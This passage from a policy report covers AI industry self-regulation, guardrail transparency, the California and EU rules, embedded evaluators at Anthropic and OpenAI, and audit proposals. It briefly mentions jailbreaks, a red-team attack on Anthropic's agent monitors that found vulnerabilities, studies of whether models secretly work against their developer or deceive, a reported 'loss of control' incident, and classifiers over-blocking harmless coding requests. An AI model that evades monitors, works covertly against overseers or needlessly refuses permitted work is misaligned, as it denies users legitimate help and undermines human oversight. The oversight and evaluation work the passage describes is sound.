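FINRA faces less risk from such lawsuits because the SEC supervises it. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that competition law didn't apply even to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, a form of price-fixing, because Congress had given the SEC the power to oversee them. If the AI companies went ahead without federal oversight, they would lose this possible legal protection and the public's main reason to trust the body.

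### Would the largest companies write rules that suit them?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a small group of large competitors writing the rules for everyone else.

Rules can favour large companies without mentioning size. If the Authority required outside testing that cost $5 million for each new model, Google could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to give up a model to pay for it. Bank and government customers could also insist on the Authority's approval, which would make the standard hard to avoid even though it is voluntary.

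Developers of open-weight models have even more to lose. A seemingly neutral rule that every developer must run safety classifiers and monitor accounts can't be enforced on a model that customers run on their own machines. These models are also the cheapest competition the three companies face. Mozilla estimated in a September report that open-weight models were a little more than four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the site that many people in these companies sincerely believe their warnings about safety, but that the companies are also commercially vulnerable.

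A rule that hurts open-weight developers could still be justified, because users can remove those models' guardrails. The rule would be more suspicious if the Authority refused to consider a cheaper or more flexible one that gave the same protection. To judge that, outsiders would need to see which alternatives the Authority rejected and why.

The critics have interests too. Cohere competes with all three companies. It also came last in SaferAI's scoring, so strict common standards could mean a lot of work for it. Gomez could still be right about who should write those standards.

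Supporters of an industry body argue that only the developers know enough and can move fast enough to set standards. Good evidence supports the claim about speed. The Frontier Model Forum released its jailbreak ratings about four months after Anthropic published its first draft, while a law that listed technical safeguards could be out of date before it took effect. CAISI's small budget also supports Hassabis's argument that serious testing needs industry money.

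The argument about knowledge is weaker, because the tests by AISI and FAR.AI showed that outsiders have the skill. They often lack time and access to models, but developers could give them both without controlling the standards. A better design would have developers pay for the Authority and supply its technical evidence, while people from outside the industry hold most of the votes, as they do on FINRA's board.

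### Two routes through Congress

A law could solve the antitrust problem. If Congress required every developer to pass a test before release, the companies would all follow the same rule without making an agreement among themselves. A law could also cover developers that would never join a voluntary body.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act includes a provision on independent verifiers, which are outside organisations that would check developers' safety work. Congress does not seem to have passed the bill as of early December 2026.

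Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential draft bill in Congress before Politico published it on October 16. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

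Without licences, developers could choose the most lenient evaluator, and no authority could disqualify an evaluator that did careless work. The court requirement would protect developers from sudden orders like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June. But it would be difficult to meet before release, when evidence about a new model is most limited and most of it belongs to the developer.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. It doesn't seem to have published a new version, and no member of Congress is known to have introduced the draft as a bill.

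## What the public can see

No US federal law requires developers to explain their guardrails, so the public mostly sees what developers choose to publish. Developers have published a fair amount about which requests their models should refuse, but much less about how well the guardrails work and what partners have told them.

The table below shows what each group can see of the 2026 cybersecurity guardrails. "Unknown" means that no public document seems to settle the question, so a group may see more than the table shows.

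| | Public | Customers | Partners | Independent evaluators | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail criteria | Thresholds and use categories, but not classifier settings | Unknown beyond what is public | Their own access rules; the rest unknown | Test tasks that the developer supplies | Classifier scores and documents on how the safeguards work, for some Claude models |
| Test results | Developers' summaries and some independent tests | Unknown beyond what is public | Their own; others' unknown | Their own; staff working inside a company see more | Their own; others' unknown |
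| Known failures | Selected cases, usually without working prompts | Unknown beyond what is public | What they find; members of the Frontier Model Forum also share some jailbreaks | What they find; staff working inside a company may see more | Known weaknesses in some tests; Anthropic has promised to report significant jailbreaks |
| Partner list | Some names, such as Glasswing's 11 launch partners | Unknown beyond what is public | Unknown | Unknown | US officials reportedly had an approved list of 111 organisations for Mythos |
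| Partner feedback | A few accounts, such as Cloudflare's | Unknown beyond what is public | Their own, and what others choose to share | Unknown | Some, such as Amazon's report on Fable 5 |
| Contract terms | Access rules and outlines of some evaluators' terms | Their own | Their own | Their own | Their own; the rest unknown |

The public knows least about the partners. Roughly 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing by June, but no full list of them seems to be public. Anthropic credits Amazon, Microsoft and Google with helping to develop its scale for rating jailbreaks, but it doesn't seem to have published their comments. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the three companies made the scale stricter or more lenient, or changed very little.

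### Reasons for keeping details secret

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything about the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Governments have the further reason that some of their tests are classified.

The danger from attackers is a strong reason to withhold working jailbreaks and classifier scores, which an attacker could use immediately, but a weak reason to withhold the rules. An attacker can already find out that Fable 5 refuses to write ransomware by asking it to. In July Anthropic published its four categories of cybersecurity requests and its draft severity scale, and the Frontier Model Forum released a similar scale in the autumn. Nobody seems to have reported an attack that relied on these documents, though that doesn't prove they are harmless,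 since investigators may never learn what an attacker has read.

Whether to publish test results is harder to decide. A criminal could learn from FAR.AI's comparison that Grok 4.5 was much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, but so could customers, and the comparison gave SpaceXAI a reason to improve. Most of the techniques were already public, so publishing the totals probably did more good than harm.

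Trade secrets include a model's design and the data and computing power used to train it. A company can usually describe a guardrail and how often it fails without revealing these, but some information matters for both safety and business. According to a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions when outsiders evaluate a company.

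Companies can also leave out information that has little commercial value to a rival. According to the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, AI had sped up the company's research a great deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version that METR, the non-profit evaluator, could read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a doubling, and the company added that the pace might plausibly have doubled already. Disclosing this uncertainty would hardly have helped a rival train a model, so trade secrecy is a poor reason for omitting it.

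Criteria can be public even when the test questions are classified. OpenAI published the definition of its Critical level for cyber abilities, so outsiders can discuss whether that level is sensible without seeing the tests. The White House could also publish its unclassified review framework.

These reasons don't explain every omission. Anthropic hasn't published how much more often Fable 5's classifier blocked harmless coding requests after the June repair, and the Forum hasn't published how many jailbreaks its members have shared. Neither number would help an attacker or show a rival how to train a model. But a high rate of mistaken blocks would be embarrassing, which may be part of why developers seldom publish the figure.

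### What California and the European Union require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice sets out how developers of the most powerful models can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to developers that don't sign.

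| | SB 53 | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Guardrails | Publish a framework that explains how the company reduces catastrophic risks and checks that its measures work | Describe the safeguards and the evidence for them in a report to the EU's AI Office |
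| Outside testing | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | Use qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no evaluator can be found |
| What the public gets | The framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
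| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California gives the public more documents, while the EU gives its regulator more detail and expects more outside testing. Both let developers remove sensitive material from what they publish. Under California's SB 53, a developer must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. That description is useful because readers at least learn that something is missing.

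SB 53 covers only part of the work on cyber guardrails. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition includes expert-level help from a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a jailbroken model to write ransomware and then directed the attack personally, the attack might fall outside the definition, even though preventing such attacks is one of the main purposes of Fable 5's classifiers.

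The incident rules also leave out most jailbreaks, because they generally apply once a model has caused serious harm or escaped its developer's control. Amazon's finding in June, which caused no known harm, probably wouldn't have been reportable in California or the EU. Reports to California's Office of Emergency Services stay confidential, though from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without company names.

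Whether a release to partners falls under these rules depends on what the partners do with the model. Under SB 53, a model counts as deployed when a developer lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to a red team therefore doesn't trigger a public report. Project Glasswing probably does, because the partners used Mythos Preview to scan their own software.

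The EU's main reporting duties begin when a developer places a model on the European market, which can include a limited release to businesses. In April, Glasswing's named partners were all American, so it was less clear whether those duties applied than after it expanded abroad in June.

Even where the rules apply, a developer doesn't have to tell the public who its partners are, what they said about the guardrails or what their contracts require. A company could comply with SB 53 and still keep most of its joint work secret.

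Lawsuits may reveal more. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's claim that 80 incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, showed a "loss of control". If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, some of OpenAI's internal records could become public.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would see confidential information and tell the public what they concluded from it.

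Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff had started work there. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design because METR may also work for other companies, but that Anthropic says it will generally try to share it when a question is important enough.

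OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Their terms differ, and the two that are known in most detail are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people; end date unknown | Six people for four months | Team size unknown; six weeks from early December |
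| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception |
| Access | Similar to that of in-house risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
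| Right to publish | No company veto | Two reports; statements by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | One report, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
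| Can the evaluator object publicly? | Yes, without revealing what was removed | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | It can disclose if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. These are good protections for a short project, and other evaluators could copy them.

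METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This is less than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work seems closer to consulting than an independent check.

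Critics say OpenAI hasn't kept its September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

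The criticism is fair when applied to the promise. An assessor who can read only selected records can check OpenAI's answers to the questions in its agreement, but may miss a problem that nobody thought to include. The blogger thezvi also notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though he welcomes the projects as useful work by credible organisations.

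An earlier investigation shows that access can matter, and that a company can affect a report without using any formal power to redact it. After the Hugging Face break-in, researchers from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Reuters, they edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their findings in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that they had made some decisions partly for fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents.

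Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses too. The company chooses its evaluators and gives only METR the highest of its three levels of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, has the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Another evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, will test model safeguards, but Anthropic is paying for the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. That much money will make it hard for Faculty to appear independent.

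Six people are also few for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

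Secrets are also at risk once a company shares them. In March attackers stole a METR key for using public AI models, and in May they tried to reach its internal data through a part of its systems that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. These incidents are a reason to limit how evaluators store information, but not to let a developer edit their conclusions.

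Most of this embedded work examines whether models misbehave on their own, especially during training and internal use. The public will learn less from it about whether a criminal can get past the guardrails on a released model. SecureBio and Faculty are more likely to study that, but they have weaker rights to publish than METR.

### What METR has published so far

METR was publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports before its staff began working inside the company. For a review of the February 2026 report, it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. That exercise,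 the closest any of this work has come to testing a guardrail, found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Competing companies can evidently let the same evaluator publish useful findings without revealing their secrets to one another.

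METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was much more heavily redacted. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between August 12 and October 29. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's estimate that AI tools accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

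Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. That argument is stronger for this evidence, which concerned how to improve models quickly, than it would be for guardrails, because the public would be safer if a rival copied a good safety classifier.

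Anthropic's power to redact limited the published evidence more than METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but, awkwardly for the company, thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

McCandlish also wrote that this project was separate from the promise to embed evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The six METR staff who arrived under that promise had apparently not published an assessment by early December, so the public has yet to see how their stronger rights work in practice.

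Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too new for evaluators' verdicts on companies' claims to be enough. The field has no settled methods, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop them. Her argument also applies to jailbreaks, because outsiders can't judge a dispute like the one between Anthropic and Trajectory Labs from the verdict alone.

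### A proposal for regular audits

In January 2026, more than 40 researchers proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Outside auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and would compare the companies' practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, as well as its models.

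The researchers propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit. At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly. At AAL-3, they would leave fewer assumptions unchecked, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any major deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of these two levels. The researchers recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

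By this description, METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, while Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI look closer to AAL-1. No official body has rated either arrangement. A shared label would still help, because both companies describe their evaluators as embedded even though the evaluators' access is very different.

The proposal would also change current guardrail tests in three ways. Auditors would state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. An audit of Fable 5's original guardrails, for example, would have needed a new check after the June repair. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit with government-approved standards would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

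Under the proposal, the public would often get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full version. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more can't by itself create trust, because many details are properly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Cotra's objection is strongest here, because a summary from an accredited auditor could make a weak test look more reliable than it is. A workable compromise would be to publish the methods, failure rates and reason for each redaction, and keep the prompts and training details secret.

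Several of the researchers work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could get more work from such a system. But they propose rules that would restrict their own organisations, including disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. Paying for audits remains a problem, and the researchers only call for urgent work on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors.

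### Grading the companies' openness

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

The area closest to transparency is called Information Sharing. These were the grades:

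| Company | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D- |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | D- | F |

Every company except Meta got a better grade for sharing information than it got overall, and Meta's two grades were the same. Publishing documents is probably easier than managing risks well, though the experts may also have graded information sharing more generously.

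The grades measure openness about guardrails only indirectly. Two of the ten indicators cover the instructions companies give their models and the behavior they intend. Two more cover reporting incidents to governments and openness about extreme risks, and one covers companies' positions on regulation. The other five cover voluntary commitments and participation, including whether a company signed the EU code and answered the institute's own survey. No indicator directly measures whether a company publishes its classifiers' error rates, its partners' feedback or its contracts. The index covers outside testing and bug bounties in a separate area, Risk Assessment, where no company scored above C+.

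Only five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. They also have the five highest overall scores. Answering earned credit and let companies supply evidence that the public didn't have, though more open companies may also be more willing to answer. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

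The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the grades don't reflect the use categories and severity scale that Anthropic published in July, or the evaluators who began work inside the companies that autumn. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between Anthropic's B+ and OpenAI's B- is weak evidence that Anthropic is more open now.
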